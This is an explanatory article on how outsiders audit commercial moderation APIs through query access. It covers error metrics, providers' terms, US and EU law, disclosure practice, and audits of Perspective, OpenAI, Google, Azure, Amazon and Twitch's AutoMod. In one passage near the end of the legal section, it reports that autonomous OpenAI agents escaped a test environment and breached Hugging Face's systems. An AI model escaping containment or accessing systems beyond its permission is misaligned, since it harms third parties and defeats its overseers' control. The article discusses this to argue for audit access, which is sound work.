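# Auditing closed-source moderation APIs through query access

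## What a moderation API does and what outsiders can see

A moderation API (application programming interface) is an online service that lets other programs submit text or images and returns scores or labels for categories of harmful content, such as hate, threats or sexual material. The company that runs the service is the provider. The deployer is whoever uses the output to decide what happens to the content, such as a newspaper with a comment section, a game with a chat channel or a firm that builds a product on a language model. The scores or labels come from a classifier, a model that the provider has trained on examples of harmful and harmless content. Providers of closed services keep the model and its training examples private, and often the model's version too.

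Outsiders can still test such a classifier by sending it text and reading the results. An audit does this systematically to find out which errors the classifier makes, whom they affect and how easily its output changes. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial services. On one collection of mostly implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs, the services missed between roughly a third and three quarters of the hateful texts. They also tended to flag harmless text that mentioned Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people.

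### From comment to decision

The documentation for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes the sample sentence "You are so obtuse." Suppose a reader posts it under a news article. The newspaper's software sends the sentence and a language code to a moderation API. It usually sends nothing about who wrote the comment, whom it addresses or what came before, so the sentence gets the same score in a quarrel as in a joke between friends. The API returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, for example 0.83 for insult, 0.12 for hate speech and 0.01 for threat.

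The newspaper then applies a threshold, the score at or above which it treats a text as harmful. The comment counts as harmful if the threshold for insults is 0.8, but passes if it is 0.9. Some providers also return their own verdict. OpenAI returns scores, a true-or-false flag for each category, and another flag for the whole text. Microsoft's current service returns a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 instead of a fraction.

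The deployer decides how to act on the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe three arrangements: a human moderator sees the score and decides, humans review only the comments that score close to the threshold, or the software acts alone. Besides deleting a comment, a platform can hold it back temporarily, put a warning on it, restrict it by age or country, or stop recommending it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective API, discourages full automation, as does Microsoft in its *Transparency Note* for customers.

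A score expresses the model's confidence, not the severity of the text. Jigsaw warns that a comment with a toxicity score of 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one with 0.7. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such comments are toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026) note that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Kivlichan (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*) says the scores from OpenAI's current model more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation. The same score can therefore mean different things at different services.

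### Counting the errors

Suppose an auditor has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, with labels that everyone accepts, and the API scores them like this:

| Score returned | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 55 | 2 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 25 | 8 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the deployer flags 80 of the harmful texts and 10 of the harmless ones. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts flagged, is 10 per cent. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful texts not flagged, is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.8, with the same model, lowers the FPR to 2 per cent and increases the FNR to 45 per cent. A high FPR means over-moderation, the flagging of legitimate speech, and a high FNR means under-moderation.

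AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 200 texts form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The 55 top-scoring harmful texts each outscore 98 harmless ones, giving 5,390 pairs, and the 25 in the middle each outscore 90, giving 2,250. Pairs within the same band count as half, which adds 55 + 100 + 900 = 1,055. The total is 8,695 out of 10,000, an AUC of about 0.87.

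A service can have a good AUC and still make many errors at a given threshold. On ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate speech mentioned above, Perspective ranked the texts fairly well. Its AUC of 0.83 was the second best of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested. But 75.4 per cent of the hateful texts scored below the threshold they used, so Perspective missed them. It flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless texts.

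When a test set is half harmful and half harmless, accuracy equals 1 minus the average of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), so readers can check whether published figures are consistent. For ToxiGen, the figures for four of the five services match this formula to within a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI's FPR of 5.6 per cent and FNR of 33.2 per cent imply an accuracy of about 81 per cent, but the printed accuracy is 70.3 per cent. An FNR near 54 per cent would fit that accuracy, so the printed FNR, which is the lowest of the five on that dataset, is probably a misprint.

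Balanced test sets also make a classifier look better by understating the share of flagged comments that are harmless. If only 100 of 10,000 real comments are harmful, the example classifier at a threshold of 0.5 flags 80 of them along with 990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flagged comments are then mistakes, even though the FPR and FNR are unchanged.

### Posts and language models

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. Moderating what people post remains a large part of the business. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists online marketplaces, game chat, messaging platforms and school software among the service's intended uses.

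AI developers use the same kind of classifier to screen what goes into a language model and what comes out. A developer who calls one of OpenAI's models can ask for moderation scores in the same request, and gets one result for the prompt and one for the answer. The model writes its answer even if the prompt is flagged, so the developer has to check the results before showing the answer to anyone. If the answer streams to the user word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word. The classifier can also flag a refusal that discusses the harmful thing the model declined to help with. When the model calls outside tools, the check covers the arguments it passes and the results it gets back, but not the tools' names or descriptions.

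Developers also screen training data. Microsoft's tutorial *Lab 3.4 Content Safety with Azure AI Foundry before production* has developers run their training dataset through the moderation service as part of a project with a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further on a smaller dataset). Research groups have screened far larger collections. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 50 used it to measure online discussion among people.

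An error has different consequences in each setting. A person whose comment disappears may notice and complain, but nobody complains when a filter drops harmless sentences about gay people from a training set. If researchers then grade the finished model with the same classifier, they will not see the loss in the grade. Because prompts, generated answers and angry comments are different kinds of text, an audit of one use is also weak evidence about another.

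### The closed services in late 2026

Hartmann and colleagues ran their experiments between March and August 2024. The Microsoft product they tested was Azure Content Moderator, which Microsoft deprecated in February 2024 and will retire on 15 March 2027. Its replacement is Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft's price list, *Content Safety*, now calls Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service sorted text into binary classes and its classifiers worked only in English, while the new one returns severity levels and handles many languages.

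OpenAI's endpoint has kept its name but runs a newer model, dated 26 September 2024, a month after the audit ended. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, as Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms. Amazon still offers toxicity detection through Comprehend, its language service, as documented in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. But AWS (2026) closed Comprehend's classifier for unsafe prompts and Rekognition's batch image moderation to new customers on 30 April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* directs customers who need the prompt classifier to Bedrock Guardrails instead. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* still documents its moderation method, and its *Cloud Natural Language pricing* still lists it. So of the five products in the 2024 audit, only Google's and Amazon's remain available under the same name with no announced successor, and the public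 cannot tell whether their models have changed.

The table of providers in the body of *Lost in Moderation* puts PaLM 2, a Google language model, in OpenAI's column and "text-moderation-001", an OpenAI name, in Google's. Its rows for model date, model version, API version and model type follow the column order of the fuller table in the appendix, where every entry is under the right provider. The comparison below therefore uses the appendix for those rows. Entries marked 2024 come from Hartmann and colleagues, and the rest come mostly from the providers' documentation.

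| Service | Model version | Training data | Annotators | Category definitions | Price | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Named snapshot, 2024-09-26 | Types of source only | "Expert annotation"; details left to a paper on an earlier model | 13 categories, a sentence or two each | Free | 250 to 5,000 requests a minute, by usage tier |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | None that users can select | Origin in outline | Part of the labelling scheme; nothing on who they were | 6 attributes, one sentence each | Free | 1 query a second (2024) |
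| Google Cloud text moderation | PaLM 2, August 2023 (2024) | Not disclosed (2024) | Not disclosed (2024) | 16 categories, briefly defined (2024) | $0.0005 per 100 characters (2024) | 10 queries a second (2024) |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | API version only | Languages only | Not disclosed | 4 categories and 4 severity levels, a paragraph each | 5,000 records a month free, then by volume | 5 requests a second free; 1,000 per 10 seconds paid |
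| Amazon Comprehend toxicity detection | API version only (2024) | Not disclosed (2024) | Not disclosed (2024) | 7 categories; no account of how the model operationalises hate speech (2024) | $0.0001 per 100 characters (2024) | 20 queries a second (2024) |

Microsoft counts every 1,000 characters of a text, or part of that, as one record, so a text of 7,500 characters counts as eight. At the 2023 launch, 1,000 records cost $0.75 (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). OpenAI's *omni-moderation* is free, but its lowest tier allows 5,000 requests a day. The largest dataset in the 2024 audit had 50,000 comments, which would take ten days to send one at a time.

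OpenAI discloses more than it did in 2024. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the broad sources of the training data as public internet text, partner data, and material from users and paid trainers. It also reports performance by category on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Developers can also pin the version by requesting the dated snapshot by name. Microsoft gives its customers less information. A reply on its question-and-answer site, *Updates to content filtering*, says that the related filter in its Azure OpenAI service has no public changelog and that Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing the API version.

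A provider's published definitions may not show what its API is meant to flag. Microsoft defines hate as language that attacks or disparages people on the basis of attributes such as race, religion or body size. Yet its *Transparency Note* gives "you are an idiot", flagged as hate at severity 2, as an example of a correct result. The sentence mentions no such attribute, and under OpenAI's definitions it would be harassment at most. An auditor who relied on Microsoft's definition would therefore record a result that Microsoft considers correct as a false positive.

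### Degrees of access

Query access, also called black-box access, is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. How much an auditor can learn from it depends on what the output includes. A person who posts on a platform sees only whether the post stayed up, which depends on the provider's score, the deployer's threshold and perhaps a moderator's opinion. An auditor with an API account can see the score itself. If swapping one word raises a text's score from 0.05 to 0.45, the auditor can see the change, whereas a yes-or-no label with a threshold of 0.5 would stay the same.

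White-box access adds the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. Anyone can get this access with an open-weight model, which is free to download and run. Access to the training data is separate and includes the texts, their labels, the instructions to the annotators and some information about who the annotators were. A company can publish a model's parameters while withholding all of this.

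Without access to the training data, an auditor cannot know whether a model was trained on the test data. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) found in *Watching the Watchers*, a first version of the audit, that Amazon's service scored 92.2 per cent on a public set of news comments released by Jigsaw, and suspected that Amazon had trained on it. The fuller 2025 results support this suspicion. Amazon's AUC was 0.97 on those comments and between 0.73 and 0.79 on the three other datasets. Perspective, which Jigsaw makes, shows a similar drop. The comments might be easier to classify because they are longer and more explicit than most of the other texts, but OpenAI's AUC on them was 0.87, no higher than on two of the other datasets. Alternatively, Amazon may have trained on different texts with similar labels, and an auditor would need the list of training texts to find out.

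Providers can also train on sentences that resemble an auditor's test without using the exact sentences. OpenAI describes adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier model, many built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject is either a social group or an object. Auditors often test for bias with similar templates, changing only the group and comparing the scores. OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five in that part of the 2024 audit. This may reflect an improvement that extends to ordinary speech, or it may partly reflect training on short template sentences, and auditors cannot tell which from the scores alone.

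Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to discourage people from taking part further. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to annotators required only one of these conditions. A rude remark that would drive nobody out of a conversation is therefore not toxic by the published definition, but is toxic by the labels Jigsaw used to train the model. An auditor who builds a test set from the definition will count a high score for that remark as an error, although the model is reproducing its training labels correctly.

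## Permission to test, legal rights of access and disclosure of findings

A researcher who opens a developer account to audit a moderation API agrees to much the same contract as commercial customers such as newspapers and games companies. Before sending the first query, the researcher has to check that the contract permits the planned experiments and that the test texts are lawful to hold and send. The researcher also needs to plan for publication at this stage, because some providers let customers publish test results only on certain conditions.

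### What customers may test

Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood in July 2026, let customers run benchmark tests and publish the results if the publication includes everything needed to repeat the test. The customer must also let Google benchmark the customer's own public products, which is no burden for a university. But a customer "may not permit a third party to" run the tests, so a campaign group that borrows a newspaper's account has a weaker claim to permission than one that opens its own.

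Google's terms used to be stricter. An undated forum post, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes an earlier version that required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing benchmarks of its Spanner database. Such clauses are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering tests of Oracle's database led Oracle to forbid the publication of benchmarks.

AWS also permits benchmarks, under terms updated in May 2026, but the customer must both publish the replication details and give them to AWS. For beta services, AWS owns any observations that testers report to it, treats them as confidential and lets testers use them only for internal evaluation. An auditor who wants to publish should therefore wait for the service's general release.

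These replication rules let readers rerun the test. But rerunning it requires the test texts, so an auditor who complies in full also gives those texts to the provider, which could train on them before the next audit.

The restrictions in OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 do not mention benchmarks. A separate "No Publicity" clause bars each party from putting the other's name "on their websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. Read literally, the clause covers a web page that reports an audit, though OpenAI presumably aimed it at customers who advertise the connection. Microsoft applies an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct to all customers of its AI services, in addition to its Product Terms and Acceptable Use Policy, so an auditor of Azure AI Content Safety has to check all three.

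APIs are designed for automated querying, and the rules are aimed at customers who try to get around their limits. OpenAI's customers may not "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions", share login details, or buy or transfer API keys. Hartmann and colleagues sent requests to some services in parallel and planned their requests to fit each service's limit. Pooling a dozen colleagues' accounts to exceed that limit would be a breach.

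Bans on imitation affect research methods more directly, because some auditors train a surrogate model to imitate the API's answers and then experiment on the surrogate. Google Cloud's customers may not use output to "create or improve models similar to a Google Model". OpenAI prohibits using output to develop competing models, apart from a "Permitted Exception" that auditors should check before starting. OpenAI (2023) let customers build models intended mainly to "categorize, classify, or organize data", which describes a surrogate for a moderation classifier. But building one could equally count as "model extraction or stealing attacks", which the same terms banned.

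Both companies also forbid reverse engineering. Google gives "using prompts to discover training data" as an example, and it can suspend a customer on suspicion alone. This rule might cover an auditor who tries to confirm that a provider trained on a public test set. It might also cover an auditor who masks words one at a time to estimate how much each contributes to a score, as Hartmann and colleagues did with more than a million queries. They obtained only ordinary scores for ordinary inputs, so the case for calling their method reverse engineering looks weak, but the wording makes a dispute possible.

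Sending hateful text to a service that exists to detect it is normal use, but the customer remains responsible for the content. AWS can ask a customer to remove unlawful material within two business days, and can act without notice if the content is illegal. Images raise the most serious problem because possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the US and the UK. An outside researcher therefore can't assemble a test set of them without special legal authority.

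Real posts also raise privacy questions. AWS makes customers responsible for privacy notices and any necessary consents when they process personal data, and OpenAI's customers guarantee that they have the rights to everything they submit. Auditors need to resolve these questions before they submit comments collected from a live forum. They can avoid most of the problem by writing their own test sentences, though these may be less like real comments.

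### The risks of breaking the terms

The most likely penalty for breaking a provider's terms is losing the account. OpenAI can suspend any customer who violates its agreement or policies, usually after trying to give notice. A suspension halfway through an audit can leave the researcher with results for only some groups.

The financial risk is harder to estimate. OpenAI's agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is nothing for someone who used only the free moderation endpoint. But the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer who breaches the restrictions loses the agreement's protection against claims for lost profits and other indirect damage. A researcher who knowingly broke a rule to serve the public interest could lose both protections.

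In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access, many audits would be federal crimes. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers sued over their plan to create fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal trial court held that violating the sites' terms in this way would not breach the Act.

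The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had accepted money to search a licence-plate database, using a login that was valid for police work. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put parts of a computer off limits or whether a contract can too.

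Under *Van Buren*, an auditor who queries an API with a valid key through the normal route is fairly safe from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Returning under a new name after a suspension is much riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable under the Act for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

Auditors can still face civil claims where the criminal law doesn't apply. In 2022 an appeals court ruled for the data company hiQ, finding that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. The Justice Department also told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work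 on security flaws, which may not include a classifier's bias against Muslims, and it doesn't stop private companies from suing.

A 2013 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise illegal access to information systems where the offender gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, state that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution. National laws can be broader, so auditors in Germany and France may face different risks.

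The EU's Software Directive lets anyone who has the right to use a copy of a program observe and test how it works, and it voids contract terms that forbid this. This might override some bans on reverse engineering. But users of a cloud API never receive a copy of the program, so it is uncertain whether they have this right.

Auditors have less reassurance in the United Kingdom. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament included no public-interest defence when it passed the Act. An auditor with a valid account can argue that the provider authorised the access, but that argument is much weaker once the provider has objected in writing.

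### Proposals for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. The first was not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure and privacy. The second was to protect researchers from account suspension, with independent reviewers such as universities vouching for them and an appeals process for those who lose access.

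The second commitment probably matters more to someone auditing a moderation API. Lawsuits are expensive and attract publicity, but an automated system can suspend an account in seconds without anyone at the company deciding to silence a critic. A researcher who sends thousands of slurs and threats looks much like an abuser, and so needs a person to contact who can tell the difference.

Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft of their paper, had extended its legal safe harbour for security researchers to some research on model safety, but they found its scope ambiguous. They also noted that Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API but gave no explicit legal immunity. Auditors studying unequal error rates should therefore ask the provider for written confirmation that their project qualifies, since a policy on vulnerabilities may not cover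 unfairness.

### What European law gives auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to data. Under Article 40(4), the national regulator can require very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to provide data for research on systemic risks. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

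The detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025. Its recitals give data on content moderation systems and processes as an example of what researchers may request. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but must propose an alternative. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann said that assessing what Facebook, Instagram or TikTok removed had been nearly impossible, and that the DSA was opening possibilities.

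Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, a right of access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including one over researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, including by scraping. A platform covered by the DSA therefore cannot use its terms to take away this right.

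Under Article 37 of the DSA, each very large platform must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance at least once a year, and must give the firm the data and access it needs. The platform later publishes the report, although it can remove confidential information. These auditors see far more than an outsider with an API key, but the platform chooses them, and their job is to assess compliance rather than publish a classifier's error rates for each group. Article 15 also requires many online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

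Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google has to provide data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but Jigsaw, which supplies Perspective, does not. The gap also affects Google's own services, because the Commission designates individual services, such as YouTube, Search and Maps, rather than whole companies. A moderation API isn't an online platform, because it doesn't distribute anything to the public, so Google Cloud's own moderation service would also fall outside Article 40.

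A researcher can sometimes seek data from the deployer. If a very large platform used a bought-in classifier, the researcher could request the platform's recorded scores and thresholds, but the platform could not hand over training data that only its supplier holds. Smaller deployers have no duty under Article 40 of the DSA to provide even the scores. Under the DSA's recitals, a newspaper's comment section may be too minor a part of its service to count as a platform, although newspapers were among Perspective's best-known users.

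The EU's AI Act does not close the gap. Its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation, so scoring comments does not alone make an API subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks and report serious incidents.

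These duties could cover a language model underneath a moderation service, such as the PaLM 2 model that Google used in 2024. It is less clear whether they also apply to the finished classifier, because it only returns scores. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Outside researchers can send evidence to the regulator, but the Act gives them no right to evaluate the model themselves.

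Without such a right, the company sets the conditions, even after an incident far more serious than a misclassified comment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

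### Providers' reasons for limiting access

Goyal and colleagues say that companies refuse deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information. They add that even query access carries risks, since people have used APIs to copy models, extract training data and find ways around safeguards. Hartmann and colleagues mention a concern specific to moderation, that people who know how a filter works can write text that evades it.

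The last concern applies strongly to a list of blocked words or a reliable method of disguising threats, but much less to error rates by group. Knowing that a service wrongly flags many harmless sentences about Jewish people doesn't help anyone post antisemitic abuse. Publishing that the service misses abuse against particular groups is more delicate, because it could show abusers whom to target. Even so, deployers need that information to arrange human review, and the people targeted already see the abuse that gets through.

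Hartmann and colleagues answer the trade-secret argument by citing Perspective. Its maker, Jigsaw, published performance figures, guidance on thresholds and some evaluation data while running it as a major service, which shows that a provider can disclose this much and keep operating. But Perspective was free, so Jigsaw had less revenue to protect than a company that sells its classifier, and the example doesn't show how much such a company would lose by disclosing the same information.

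Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' comments but a poor reason to withhold annotators' instructions or a history of model versions. In simulated fairness audits of small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. A provider worried about its secrets could therefore offer researchers a larger free query quota instead of deeper access to the model.

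### Telling the provider and the public

It is usually safest to notify the provider after collecting the results and before publishing them. The provider then can't give the auditor's account special treatment during the test, but it can still point out a mistake, such as a wrong threshold or a retired model version, before publication. Security researchers often allow 90 days for a repair. Attackers gain little from learning about an unequal error rate, so a few weeks for comment may be enough. A longer delay is justified if the audit finds a simple trick that gets threats past the filter.

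Attaching an unpublished test set to a fault report could allow OpenAI to train on it. OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to improve its services without their agreement, and Google Cloud promises not to train on customer data without permission. But OpenAI's agreement lets it use customers' feedback "without restriction or compensation", and a fault report may count as feedback. A summary with a few examples would let the company investigate the fault while keeping most of the test set unseen.

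Public readers need to see enough of the offensive material to judge whether the labels are right. *Lost in Moderation* opens with a warning, masks letters in many of the slurs and moves many of the worst examples to an appendix with a second warning. The stated reason for reproducing the terms is transparency. For a full dataset, an auditor can require users to register and accept conditions, as ToxiGen does. Before release, the auditor should remove names and account details from real posts, and may need to paraphrase quotations because searching for the exact words can lead back to the author. An auditor who restricts access to the data must still meet any replication rule in the provider's terms.

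The best evidence that providers respond to audits comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial APIs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. All three made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the APIs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent.

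Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon, which the first audit had left out, and found an error rate of 31.4 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that being named in public led the other companies to act, though three companies are too few to prove it, and they may already have been working on improvements. Amazon publicly disputed the findings and criticised the method.

Moderation providers have a mixed record of responding to reported problems. In 2017, users noticed that Perspective gave sentences such as "I am a gay black woman" high toxicity scores. Jigsaw's researchers acknowledged the problem, added harmless examples that mentioned the affected groups to the training data, and published their method. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that neutral sentences naming a group made up 6 per cent of the Perspective false positives they examined, against 15 to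 27 per cent at the other four services. The correction seems to have lasted, but it was incomplete, since all five services, including Perspective, still tended to score sentences naming LGBTQIA+ people higher than matching sentences about the majority group.

Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that developers had apparently not corrected biases that researchers had documented for years. In the most extreme result, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues urged Google to recalibrate the model.

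## Deciding what is tested and what counts as an error

Before counting errors, an auditor decides whether to test the API or a product built on it, what kind of harm to test for, and how high a score has to be to count as a detection. Each decision can change the result. For example, Google's extreme figure for texts about Jewish people may partly reflect how the auditors combined Google's categories.

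### The API or the product

Rieder and Skop (2021) point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the tools built on Perspective determine what text it receives and how they use the result. One of these tools is Talk, a comment system for news sites. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, Talk's default toxicity threshold is 0.8. A reader whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk hides it until a moderator decides. An audit of Perspective would count a harmless comment that scored 0.85 as a false positive, but on a site that uses Talk, the reader might only have to wait for a moderator's decision.

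In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a finished product that streamers on the live-video site Twitch use to filter their chat. They wanted a platform with machine-learning filters where nobody outside the team would see the hateful messages they posted. After surveying the 43 largest platforms that host users' content, they chose Twitch, partly because AutoMod gives a reason for each message it holds back.

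The researchers set up isolated streaming accounts and ran three bots. One posted messages, another recorded the messages that appeared in chat, and the third collected AutoMod's notices about held messages. They sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus contain real social media posts, ToxiGen contains text generated by a language model, and DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The researchers set all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters to the maximum. These filters cover disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender.

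| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked harmless messages as often as hateful ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. DynaHate also accounts for most of the hateful messages that AutoMod caught. Going by the dataset sizes in the paper, the detection rate on the other three datasets combined was about 9 per cent. The overall detection rate of 22 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of datasets.

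Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Adding a slur was therefore enough to trigger the filter, but it also made the messages more hateful, so the test can't show whether AutoMod uses context.

Testing harmless sentences gives better evidence of whether AutoMod takes context into account. Twitch's guidelines allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 98.5 per cent of them at the maximum setting and 89.5 per cent at a middle setting. One of the sentences was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". Others contained swear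 words that a streamer using the strictest setting might well want to block.

AutoMod's stricter settings caught little more implicit hate than its looser ones. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3 per cent of hateful messages at its lowest active setting and 6.4 per cent at its highest. It also blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the team sent them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones. The harmless messages were unrelated, so this did not test a real conversation.

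A product can also contain more than one filter. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, and most of these contained slurs. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a Twitch-wide word list stopped them first. They report that 54.8 per cent of hate about sexuality and gender was stopped this way, which must mean 54.8 per cent of the blocked messages, since the total detection rate was only 17.5 per cent. With the race and religion filter switched off, this early filter accounted for 37.4 per cent of the detected hate against Black people, 6.1 per cent of that against Jewish people and 8.6 per cent of that against Muslims. Some of the difference in protection between groups may therefore come from the word list rather than the classifier.

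Auditing a product shows what its users experience, but it rarely explains the errors as well as auditing an API can. AutoMod gives no scores, so Shukla and colleagues could not calculate an AUC or test thresholds beyond its five settings. They also measured only whether AutoMod held a message, although a streamer's moderators can still approve it.

Testing a live platform carries legal risks too. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, so the team created about 30 accounts to finish the work. They cited *Sandvig v. Barr* to defend breaking Twitch's terms, but opening new accounts after a ban is closer to the conduct that led to liability in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

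### Toxicity, hate speech and policy violations

Toxicity, hate speech and policy violations overlap, but they are different things to test for. "You are an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. A polite argument that Muslims should lose the right to vote is hate speech under most definitions, though it contains no rude words. An advertisement for illegal drugs is neither toxic nor hate speech, but it breaks most platforms' rules.

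Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotators' instructions accepted either. This mismatch can distort an audit considerably. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 20 meet both conditions, 15 are only rude, 5 are polite but likely to drive people away, and 60 are neither. A classifier that learned the annotators' labels perfectly would flag the 40 comments that meet at least one condition. An auditor using the published definition would count only 20 of those as toxic and record the other 20 as false positives. With 80 non-toxic comments under that definition, the false positive rate would be 25 per cent.

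The condition about leaving is also hard to judge from the text alone, because the same comment may drive one reader away and draw another into an argument. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. An auditor can get clearer results by asking annotators about rudeness, threats and attacks on groups separately.

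Once the concept is clear, the auditor must map the provider's categories onto the labels in the test set. In their audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues collected every category score from each API, chose the categories that best matched each dataset, and used the highest of those scores. Taking the maximum makes sense for hate speech because a hateful text may score high for insult at one service and for identity attack at another.

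The maximum score across categories tends to increase with the number of categories. Suppose each category wrongly reaches the threshold on 2 per cent of harmless texts, independently of the others. With 6 categories, as in Perspective, about 11 per cent of harmless texts would reach the threshold in at least one category. With 16, as in Google's service, about 28 per cent would. Real categories overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but the service with more categories would still tend to look worse.

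Irrelevant categories distort audit results more. Google's 16 categories include religion and belief, health, politics, finance and legal matters, which are sensitive topics rather than types of abuse. A harmless sentence about a synagogue should score high for religion. If an auditor includes that category when taking the maximum score, the sentence counts as a false positive for hate speech.

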